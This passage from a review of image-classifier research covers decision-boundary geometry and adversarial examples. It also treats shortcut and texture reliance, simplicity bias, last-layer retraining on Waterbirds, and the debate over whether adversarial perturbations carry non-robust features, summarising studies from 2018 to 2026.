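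This conclusion has limits. The researchers counted a boundary only if it fell within the valid pixel range, which for the ordinary network could exclude up to 60 percent of the random combinations. On handwritten digits, the boundary fell outside that range 90 percent of the time in six-dimensional subspaces, and for most digits the search found fewer than 30 directions. For CIFAR-10, the researchers stopped at 50 dimensions, less than 2 percent of the 3,072 available, because going further took too much computation. The search also takes the best direction it can find at each step, so the true distances could be smaller.

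Even so, the results contradict the suggestion by Szegedy's group that adversarial examples lie in small isolated pockets, and a 2019 proposal that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause them. A protrusion would bring the boundary close to an image in a few directions but leave it far away in the directions between them. The results support Goodfellow's view that adversarial examples fill broad regions, but they also show that a network can't be even roughly linear over the whole neighbourhood of an image. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, a linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine boundaries around any class, and a change parallel to all nine could not alter the label. The search would therefore stop after at most nine directions, but it found at least 50.

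Paiton and colleagues also measured how the boundary bends. A circle of radius R has a curvature of 1/R, and a straight line has zero curvature. A surface in many dimensions can bend by different amounts in different directions, and its *principal curvatures* list these amounts. Computing them requires finding how fast the direction perpendicular to the boundary turns as a point moves along the boundary. The calculation needs smooth scores, so the group replaced the relu functions with a smooth alternative. They measured curvature for 50 images, in 10 directions each.

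At every point, the boundary was saddle-shaped, curving one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. It curved more near adversarial examples than along paths between test images, and more within the subspaces the search had found than within random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and more distant, especially near the images. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the network's design or accuracy did.

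A boundary can be both flat and complicated, so a flatter boundary is compatible with the idea that robustness needs a more complicated one. The cross in the XOR problem is straight everywhere except where its two lines meet, yet it takes more neurons than the boundaries of h or g. This is possible because curvature describes how a boundary bends close to a point, while complexity depends on its whole shape.

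Paiton and colleagues also found that, for images in eight of the ten classes, adversarial training made the labels on the other side of the boundary more varied. They interpret this as a weaker match between closeness in the input space and closeness in meaning. If so, this would count against the hope that adversarial training makes a network organise its classes as people do, with cats next to dogs and cars next to trucks.

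The evidence that adversarial training makes neighbouring classes less related in meaning is thin. The experiments measured how evenly the neighbouring labels were spread, not how closely related they were. On the larger Wide ResNet, the spread became more even for only six of ten classes, and it became less even for cats. The changes that fooled the adversarially trained network also looked more meaningful. Ships that it took for cars, for example, had gained parts that looked like wheels. The neighbouring classes may still be less related in meaning, even though the changes that lead to them make more sense to a person.

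### The size of the boundary

A boundary with many folds has a larger surface than a smooth one, so the size of the boundary could measure how complicated a classifier is. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) asked whether networks with smaller boundaries are more accurate on new images.

The size of such a surface can be estimated from the volume of a thin layer around it, since measuring it directly is impractical in thousands of dimensions. If the layer extends a small distance ε to either side of a surface of size A, its volume is approximately 2εA. The researchers picked 100,000 random points in a chosen region and used the fast gradient sign method to check whether a change of at most ε altered the label. The share of points whose label changed gives an estimate of the layer's volume as a fraction of the region's,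 and so of the relative size of the boundary. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the number of points, not the number of dimensions.

Researchers trained small networks on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, with ten networks for each setting. They varied the dropout rate, which is the share of neurons in the last hidden layer that are switched off at random at each training step. With convolutional networks, the boundary near the training images was smallest at or just before the dropout rate that gave the highest accuracy on test images. On digits, for example, one set of networks was most accurate at a dropout rate of about 0.4 and had the smallest boundary at 0.3.

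Fully connected networks, which ignore how pixels are arranged, showed no stable pattern. On clothing, the boundary near the training images kept shrinking as dropout increased, but accuracy rose and then fell. Even in convolutional networks, the boundary midway between images of different classes generally grew with more dropout, unlike the boundary near the training images. Burfitt and colleagues say in summary that volume is inversely proportional to accuracy, but their results support a weaker claim, that in convolutional networks a small boundary near the training images tends to go with good accuracy.

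This result mildly supports the view that networks suited to images learn something simpler than a list of exceptions. But the study measured accuracy on new images from the same dataset, and its networks differed only in their dropout rates. The method also gave results too noisy to use when applied to the whole space of possible images. The critics say the oversized regions are in that space, so the volume study doesn't show whether they are right.

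### Distance and meaning

The pixel distance between two pictures is a poor guide to whether people would say the subject has changed. If a chequerboard of 50 by 50 single-pixel squares shifts sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white one black. The picture has moved 50 units, the most possible for a picture of that size, but a person sees the same chequerboard. Adding a bar of nine black pixels to the top of a 1 moves the picture only 3 units but can turn it into a 7. A classifier that judged pictures exactly as a person does would need a small margin at that 1. A small margin is therefore a fault only if the change that crosses the boundary leaves the subject the same.

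For this reason, Tanay and Griffin judged their grey half-images both by distance and by whether a person would also place them between the classes. Paiton and colleagues found a similar contrast among images that fooled their adversarially trained network. A change of length 1.12 made a ship look like a car at first glance, while a change of length 1.2 left a horse still clearly recognisable. A person might make the first error, but the second shows that the network's label depends on something other than what makes the animal a horse. Someone had to look at the images to distinguish the two errors, because the study's measurements of distance and curvature could not have done so.

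Geometry is more informative about whether a network rejects inputs that belong to none of its classes, because high confidence on noise is a failure whatever the noise looks like. It is least informative about what members of a class have in common. If a third two-cat classifier computed body shape in a hidden neuron but gave it zero weight in the scores, its boundary would still be the line x₁ = 2. A classifier that never computed body shape could have the same boundary, so no measurement of the boundary could distinguish the two.

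## Texture, background and shortcuts in new settings, 2018 to 2026

Researchers test which features a classifier uses to label an animal by changing something a person can see, such as the scenery behind the animal or the pattern on its skin, and checking whether the label changes. From 2018 they did this on a large scale, using ordinary photographs and composite pictures without adversarial pixel changes.

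### Familiar animals in new places

Biologists leave cameras in the wild to take pictures when something warm or moving passes. Each camera stays in one spot, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used such pictures in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* to measure how well classifiers work in new surroundings. Their dataset had 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, in 15 classes such as coyote, bobcat and bird. They trained a network on pictures from ten of the cameras, then tested it on pictures those cameras had taken on other days and on pictures from nine new locations.

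Beery and colleagues' network mislabelled 19.1 percent of the test images from familiar locations and 41.0 percent of those from new ones, although the region was the same and the mix of species was similar. When they cropped every picture to a box around the animal and trained a network on the crops, the error rates fell to 8.1 and 19.6 percent. Cropping cut the gap from about 22 percentage points to about 11, which suggests that the background caused much of it. But the error rate still more than doubled in new locations. The crops contained some ground and vegetation, and a new location can also bring a different type of camera, different light and unfamiliar poses. The network mistook a bobcat in an unusual pose for a raccoon, for example.

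Training on more images from the same locations hardly improved accuracy at new ones. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6 percent with a quarter of the available images from each training location, 83.0 percent with half and 83.4 percent with all of them. Networks that only had to locate an animal generalised better to new locations than networks that had to identify it. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, therefore proposed combining a general animal detector with a classifier trained on a modest number of local labels. The detectors' advantage would follow from the critics' argument, since training a general detector rewards features that animals share, while training a species classifier rewards only features that differ between species.

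Beery and colleagues' network correctly named about four out of five cropped animals in places it had never seen, which it could not have done if it had only memorised backgrounds. Their figures therefore support a milder conclusion than their description of the systems of the time as "glorified pattern-matching machines". New regions are harder still, because they have new species as well as new scenery. Researchers still use the study's pictures as a test. *WildIng* (2026), for example, pairs them with pictures from the African savanna to study what happens when a wildlife classifier is used on a different continent.

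*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a gentler test, using new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 collected by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ranking of the networks stayed almost exactly the same, and each point of accuracy gained on the old test set went with more than a point on the new one. If the drop had come from years of competition favouring networks that happened to suit the old test images, the best networks should have lost their lead. The paper instead attributes the drop to the new images being slightly harder.

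This is evidence against the idea that progress on ImageNet came only from fitting one set of pictures. It is weaker evidence about which features the better networks used, because if cows stand on grass in both the old and the new photographs, a network that has become better at detecting grass will rank higher on both.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Khurshudov had tested a few recognisers on one spotted sofa. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer to make 1,280 pictures in which the shape of one object conflicted with the texture of another. In style transfer, an algorithm adjusts an image until the features a network computes from it have the same arrangement as in one picture and the same overall mix, regardless of position, as in another. One result has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50,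 a standard convolutional neural network (CNN), gave it a 64 percent probability of being an Indian elephant, and none of its top three guesses was any kind of cat.

Ten people saw the pictures for a fraction of a second each and chose from 16 categories. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual measure of the outcome as

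shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

where N(shape) counts the answers that name the object whose shape is in the picture, and N(texture) counts those that name the object whose texture is. Answers that name neither do not count. People's shape bias was 95.9 percent and ResNet-50's was 22.1 percent. Three other networks scored between 17.2 and 42.9 percent.

To find out whether the cause was the network or its training pictures, Geirhos and colleagues restyled every ImageNet photograph after a randomly chosen painting. This left most shapes recognisable but made texture useless for identifying the class. Training on these pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81 percent. The network was also more accurate under most kinds of image distortion, though not blurring. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, its top five predictions included the right label 82.6 percent of the time, compared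 with 92.9 percent for the standard network.

Both networks had the same design and learned only to separate labelled classes. Discriminative training therefore allows a network to rely on texture wherever texture is enough to separate the classes, but does not by itself cause that reliance. On ImageNet, texture is nearly enough. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an animal's outline, had the correct ImageNet label among its top five predictions 70 percent of the time. On the restyled pictures, the same type of network did so only 10 percent of the time.

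### Removing a feature instead of opposing it

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in this experiment. The textures also contained colours and pieces of outline. They covered the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture received more evidence for the texture category. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have biased them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* also shows examples in which the texture included contours.

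Burgert and colleagues objected, more fundamentally, that the feature that decides a network's answer when features conflict may not be the one it depends on in ordinary pictures. They therefore weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into 9 squares and shuffled them. To disrupt local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, they used 36 squares. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered pictures, again in 16 categories, though this time people chose from written names. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

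| | 9 shuffled squares | 36 shuffled squares | Texture smoothed | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28 percent when shuffling broke up local shapes. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Better training greatly reduced this dependence on local shape, even when the network's design stayed the same. CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, came closest to people.

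The comparison between columns is not entirely fair, because the two changes removed different amounts of information. In the researchers' measurements on 800 pictures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape. A network's performance could drop more with shuffling simply because shuffling removed more. Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge may affect the results.

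Comparing people with networks in the same column avoids the first of these difficulties, and part of the older claim still holds. With smoothing, people lost about 2 percent of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20 percent, so the network depended more than people did on texture, but also on everything else. The shuffling result counts against Khurshudov's suspicion that a network treats a leopard as a shapeless piece of texture. Shuffling left the texture intact, so a network that only added up patches of fur should have lost little accuracy, but ResNet-50 lost most of it.

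Part of the dispute is about words. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture filled with bottles as a "bottle texture", although each bottle has a shape. A leopard's rosette could also be called either a texture or a local shape. Whatever we call it, a network that recognises leopards by their rosettes is using a small piece of the animal's surface. In the experiments with shuffled squares, people recognised nearly all the pictures cut into nine, presumably from a face or a leg still visible in one square, so these experiments don't show how much either people or networks know about an animal's overall build.

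Which features a network relies on also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images and on satellite images. Removing colour usually reduced performance greatly on the medical images, and smoothing away texture did so on the satellite images. Fields and residential areas differ mostly in their surface patterns, so a person may also use texture to tell them apart.

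Studies from 2026 still find a preference for texture in standard networks. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that these networks mostly followed texture on small conflict images, while networks also guided by language during training shifted markedly towards shape. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), the baseline network also decided by texture, but versions trained by distillation, in which one network learns from another, moved close to people's answers. The distilled networks' accuracy also fell more sharply than the baseline's as the researchers cut pictures into smaller squares and shuffled them, as one would expect of networks that use shape more. The paper nevertheless claims only a change of preference, because a network that favours shape when the two cues conflict does not necessarily rely on it. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated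 Suppression* (2026) draws the same distinction and adds that a network's intermediate layers may still encode shape when texture decides the label.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave these failures a common name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the training data and on test data of the same kind, but fails when conditions change. Their toy example is a network that learns to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, the star is at the top right or bottom left, and the moon is at the top left or bottom right. The network can separate them by shape, by counting white pixels (moons are smaller) or by position, and its accuracy on a test set from the same source does not show which rule it uses. When the researchers moved the objects around, a standard fully connected network did no better than guessing, because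 it had learned position.

The training pictures allowed several rules and did not favour shape, so something else determined which rule the network learned, as with the two networks that solved the XOR problem. The network's design was part of the reason. A convolutional network looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, so it could not have used position in this way. Which rule counts as the shortcut depends on what people wanted the network to learn.

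The paper explains shortcuts much as the critique of discriminative training does, and adds that the usual loss function does little to make a network keep learning once it has found a simple predictor. In one well-known case, a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scans, and based its predictions on that hospital's rate of pneumonia. It did much worse on scans from other hospitals.

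Animals learn shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish subtle colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. They also mention the *blocking effect*: an animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn a second cue that predicts it equally well. The students who sorted invented bugs and became indifferent to the features the bugs shared seem to have done something similar. Learning from unlabelled data does not remove the problem either. Language models like BERT, which first learn from large amounts of unlabelled text, still picked up shortcuts, such as using the word "not" to choose between arguments.

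### Why the simplest feature may win

When several features can separate the classes, training often settles on one that people didn't intend. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) suggest that this happens because training settles on the simplest feature. They define a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as possible using that feature alone. Their example is a classifier that distinguishes white swans from bears. A single cut-off on colour works except on polar bears. Shape almost always works but needs a more complicated boundary.

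A small calculation shows how training can lead a classifier to ignore the more complicated of two features. Let a be whiteness, with a = 1 for swans and a = −1 for brown bears. Let b be a measurement of shape, with b = 0 for swans, b = 1 for half of the bears and b = −1 for the other half. Separating the classes by whiteness takes one cut, at a = 0, while separating them by shape takes two, at b = −0.5 and b = 0.5.

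Give swans the label y = 1 and bears y = −1, and suppose there are equally many of each. If all weights start at zero, the first training step of a linear classifier changes each weight in proportion to the average of y times the feature:

average of ya = ½(1)(1) + ½(−1)(−1) = 1

average of yb = ½(1)(0) + ¼(−1)(1) + ¼(−1)(−1) = 0

The weight on whiteness grows, but the weight on shape doesn't move, because the two groups of bears pull it in opposite directions. A linear classifier could not have used b anyway, but a network with a hidden layer could. If the network has many other inputs and small random starting weights, b hardly affects which hidden neurons are active at the start, so the two pulls still almost cancel. Meanwhile, the growing weight on whiteness soon separates the classes, so the loss falls and the updates to all the weights shrink.

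Shah and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the starting weights and the amount of data, a trained network with one hidden layer relies almost entirely on the simple feature. In the swan example, the network would label a polar bear a swan as confidently as it would a real swan, even though the bear clearly isn't shaped like one.

The boundary is also closer to the examples than it needs to be. If every animal had 49 features like b, each swan would be √(4 + 49), or about 7.3 units, from the nearest bear. A boundary that used all the features could leave a margin of about 3.6, but a boundary at a = 0 leaves a margin of only 1. This is another way that learning just enough to separate the classes can lead to small margins.

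In their best-known experiment, Shah and colleagues made images by stacking a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or a truck, with cars always under 0s and trucks always under 1s. Four types of large network learned to separate the two classes perfectly. Randomly swapping the bottom halves between images had no effect on the networks' scores, while swapping the top halves reduced them to chance. The networks had ignored the vehicles, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when it had nothing else to learn from.

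Another experiment used artificial data in which a simple feature could predict the class correctly only 95 percent of the time, while each of several complicated features could always predict it correctly. Small fully connected networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95 percent accuracy. Neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training made them use the complicated features.

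These datasets are artificial, partly because it is hard to define a "feature" of a natural photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) make this point about the earlier work in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* and offer a rigorous definition, but for networks with a single hidden layer. In real photographs, a simple clue also seldom matches the label every time. Some cows stand on beaches, for example, and even a few such exceptions can greatly change what a network learns.

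### Good features behind a bad boundary

The experiments so far mostly show which feature determines the label. A network might still have learned the other features but given them too little weight in its last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto other backgrounds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the standard training set, 4,555 birds have a matching background, such as a waterbird on water, and 240 have the wrong one. The usual score is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the network does worst.

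Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on several versions of these data. They tested each network on birds with backgrounds and on the same kinds of bird against plain grey, with no training between the two tests.

| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
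| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any pictures of waterbirds on land, and it misclassified most of the birds in its worst group. With the background removed, it classified birds about as well as the network trained on balanced pictures, so it must have learned to recognise the birds themselves, but the background had outweighed what it learned. The researchers found that a class's score for a whole picture was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If a waterbird adds 3 to the "waterbird" score and a forest subtracts 4, the total is −1 and the label is wrong, even though the bird's contribution favours the right label.

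Unfamiliar scenery can cause errors even in a network that has not learned to link water with waterbirds. The network in the last row trained on grey backgrounds, so it had no chance to learn that link, yet its worst-group accuracy on pictures with scenery was only 75.2 percent. We therefore can't assume that the link explains every error other networks make on such pictures.

The proposed repair changes only the last layer, which draws the flat boundary in feature space. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the features from ordinary training unchanged, discarded the last layer's weights and constants, and fitted new ones by logistic regression on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from all four combinations of bird and background. They penalized large weights so that the new layer would tend to drop unnecessary features. On the standard Waterbirds data, this raised worst-group accuracy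 from 74.9 to 92.9 percent, slightly above the 91.4 percent of a leading method that used group information throughout training.

Average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent. This average weights each combination by its frequency in the training data, where the background nearly always matches, so using the background as a clue improves average accuracy. The same method raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9 to 88.3 percent on a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and only 1 percent of the pictures showed blond men.

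For Waterbirds, the critique therefore applies to the decision boundary but not to the representation, at least on the test of using the right features. The network had the features it needed but placed the boundary badly. In terms of Freiesleben's criterion, the bird features responded to birds and also affected the label, as the test on grey backgrounds shows.

The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, so the useful features may have come from there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks from scratch on stacked pictures like Shah's. When the digit at the top always matched the class, the networks got every picture in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still use the network's features to identify the lower image with high accuracy if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car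 or truck, the hardest case. When the top digit matched the class only 99 percent of the time, a new last layer could identify even the vehicles almost as accurately as a network trained on vehicles alone. The extreme results of Shah's group thus seem to need both a perfect shortcut and a large difference in difficulty between the two halves.

Larger networks showed the same pattern less strongly. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, a classifier built on ResNet-50's features correctly classified 92 percent of objects on a black background, but 86 percent when the background came from a different picture. Retraining the last layer on mixed backgrounds narrowed this gap with little loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

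Reliance on texture was harder to correct. Retraining ResNet-50's last layer on restyled pictures raised its shape bias only from 21.4 to 34.0 percent, and cut its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0 to 65.1 percent. Training the whole network on those pictures had raised shape bias to 81.4 percent. Part of the fault therefore lies in the representation. The standard features appear to contain some information about shape, but not enough, or not in a form that a weighted sum can use.

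Kirichenko and colleagues also measured the network that Geirhos's group had trained on restyled and ordinary pictures together, then on ordinary ones alone. It was more accurate than the standard network and better at locating objects, yet its shape bias was 20.5 percent, slightly below the standard network's. Kirichenko's group suggests that it had better shape features but that its last layer still favoured texture. If so, a low shape bias is weak evidence about what a network represents.

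Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on more realistic medical data. They agree that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but found that the retrained classifier was still susceptible to misleading clues. The method also requires someone to know the misleading clue, such as a hospital's metal token, or at least to collect pictures in which it no longer predicts the label.

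Recovering the bird from the background is also a limited achievement, because the features that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds need not include what the two have in common. Every picture in the Waterbirds tests contained a bird, so a network could score 94 percent on the grey backgrounds and still classify a feather duster as a landbird.

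## The dispute over whether adversarial perturbations carry real features, 2018 to 2026

An adversarial perturbation makes a classifier mislabel an image but looks like noise to people. Until 2019, most researchers explained this as a side effect of overfitting, of high dimension or of small effects adding up across pixels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that these perturbations alter patterns that people can't see but that help to classify new photographs. If so, a classifier's boundary lies close to ordinary images partly because it follows regularities in the data, and critics who deny that separating classes amounts to modelling concepts would have to argue that these regularities are not part of the concept.

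### Features that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

Here E means the average over the data. The feature is *robustly useful* if it still tends to agree with the label after the worst change δ of an allowed size:

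E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A useful *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose two features each have a usefulness of 0.9 and change at a constant rate as the input moves, the first by at most 1 per unit of distance and the second by at most 10. Moving the input by 0.25 can lower the first feature's usefulness to 0.65 and the second's to −1.6, at which point the second feature indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training depends only on the first condition, so it does not favour the more robust feature.

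Even the best possible classifier may rely on a non-robust feature. In Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries, the tilt came from a direction that told the classifier nothing about the label. Suppose instead that body shape, x₂, averages 0.01 in leopards and −0.01 in lions, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each species, and that spottedness is as before. The log-odds for leopard are then

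4x₁ + 200x₂ − 8

Using body shape lowers the error rate from 2.3 to 1.3 percent. But a typical leopard's margin falls from 2 to 0.05, because a tiny shift in body shape is now enough to move it across the boundary. Overfitting does not cause this tilt, and more training data would not remove it. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this result for normally distributed classes. The classifier is vulnerable because an attacker's change can be tiny as a distance between pictures but very large compared with how much the data vary in that direction.

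### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment in five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original training pictures.
2. Pick a target class for each picture, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as turning every cat into a deer.
3. Make a small change to the picture so that the network gives it the target label.
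4. Store the altered picture with the target label.
5. Train a new network on the altered pictures alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The altered pictures look the same as the originals to a person, so the new training set seems full of wrong labels. These are the accuracies on ordinary test photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | A reduced version of ImageNet |
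|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, target labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising. A network that learned from the visible animals would have learned to call cats deer and got nearly every test photograph wrong. The new network often recognised real deer, so the changes to the cat pictures must have contained something that also occurs in unaltered photographs of deer.

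In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a new training set. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the network's last-layer features matched those of the training picture. An ordinary network trained on the resulting pictures had some resistance to adversarial changes, although its training included none. When they built the pictures from an ordinary network's features instead, the resistance almost disappeared.

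Non-robust features would also explain why an image that fools one network often fools another, even when they shared no training pictures. Both networks would have learned the same fragile patterns. To test this, the group trained five network designs on the fixed-rule set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

These results support the critics' claim that training on labels does not favour the features people use. But they also count against the idea that the boundary is arbitrary wherever it differs from human judgement, because some of the features that look arbitrary help the network label new photographs.

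### Leaks, errors and bugs

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) identified a flaw in the version with random labels. Suppose a visible feature has the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. The feature is initially uncorrelated with the random labels, but the attack shifts it slightly towards the assigned label in every picture, and a network could learn from this small, consistent shift. Goh estimated that such leaks explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original researchers' reply, explains that the fixed rule avoids this problem. A cat labelled as a dog still has a value of about 0.9, so a network that relied on the visible feature would misclassify ordinary pictures.

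*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a new network can learn to classify ordinary photographs from a training set in which every picture is unaltered and every label is wrong. Engstrom and colleagues suggest how this could happen. If a fairly accurate network labels a horse on green grass a frog, its mistake reflects the fact that frogs often appear against green, and a second network trained on many such mistakes can learn that association. They regard this as another case of their own hypothesis, and it is consistent with it. But it also means that a network could learn from apparently wrong labels by using visible features, such as backgrounds, rather than patterns people can't see.

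The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. The usual attack moves a picture towards the target class by following the network's gradient. In doing so, it may add real features of that class, such as a little blue when the target is an aeroplane. Nakkiran looked for changes that fool one network f without adding anything that other networks would respond to. He trained ten more networks on the same task and minimised

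loss(f, x, target label) + average loss(other networks, x, correct label)

The first term drives f to the wrong label, while the second keeps the other ten on the correct label. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10 with images from both attacks.

| | Usual attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures that fool f | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Altered pictures that fool a separate, ordinary network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
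| Accuracy on correct labels after training on altered pictures | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy on labels shifted by the rule | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's changes fooled the original network f almost every time, but the new network learned nothing useful from them. It had only the visible animals to learn from, so it learned to call cats deer. Even with the usual attack, the network in this replication followed the visible animals more often than the hidden patterns. Engstrom and colleagues report the opposite result for their networks, so which one a network follows more often seems to depend on details such as the kind and size of the change.

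He also constructed a problem in which, he argues, the data have no non-robust features. Every picture is nearly all black or nearly all white, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A straight boundary can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network trained on 10,000 such pictures had a robust boundary after one pass, but after it had trained long enough to fit the wrong labels too, a change of 0.01 per pixel could flip its classification of almost every test picture. As with the half-black and half-white images in Tanay and Griffin's experiment, fitting the exceptions brought the boundary close to the other pictures.

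Nakkiran's results show that some adversarial examples, though not necessarily all, are defects of a particular network. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never denied this. They had claimed that removing such defects would still leave the vulnerability that comes from useful features. They also note that the changes that carried no useful features were the ones that did not fool other networks, as their explanation predicts. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on this division, separating examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not.

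The exchange weakened the definition of a non-robust feature more than it weakened the experiment. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because, for any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data. The tilted two-cat classifier's score, 4x₁ + 12x₂ − 8, is an example. It is useful because it depends on spottedness, and easy to flip because it also has a useless dependence on body shape. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that they can't explain the experiment's results. An attack would flip only the useless part, so a network trained on the altered pictures would associate the useful part with the wrong label and fail on ordinary photographs.

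### Whether other kinds of learning use the same patterns

A pattern that helps a network choose between labels might be useless for anything else. To test this, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, built sets of pictures with mainly robust or mainly non-robust features by matching last-layer values. They trained networks on each set in four ways, one of which used labels. The three methods without labels were *contrastive learning*, which teaches a network to recognise two altered copies of the same picture; *masked image modelling*, which teaches it to fill in missing patches; and *diffusion*, which teaches it to remove added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same training method achieved on normal pictures.

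When CIFAR-10 networks learned from labels, as in the original study, robust and non-robust features scored similarly, at 0.854 and 0.823. Across the four kinds of learning that Li and colleagues compared, the lowest score was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples fooled networks of different designs that had learned from labels, but rarely fooled networks that had learned in another way. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of learning.

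The main test used features from networks trained on labels, which might have favoured that kind of learning. But non-robust features from the other three kinds of network did not transfer either, so each way of learning seems to have its own. Contrastive learning also works by telling examples apart, yet it failed to use the non-robust features from labelled training, so the division isn't simply between telling things apart and modelling them.

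This makes the patterns less like parts of a concept, because anything that helps define a deer should also help a network fill in a missing part of one. They are still real, since they predicted the labels of new photographs. The study also weakens the evidence for robust features. Under a stronger set of attacks, ordinary networks trained on the supposedly robust pictures got at most about 19 percent right, so removing fragile patterns was not enough to make a network robust.

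Non-robust features may cause errors even without an attack. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images that adversarially trained networks label more accurately than ordinary ones do, and attributes the difference to non-robust features. Such a set exists for any two classifiers that make different mistakes, so its existence alone is little evidence for that explanation. The explanation needs to be tested on networks other than those used to develop it.

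### Many features in few neurons

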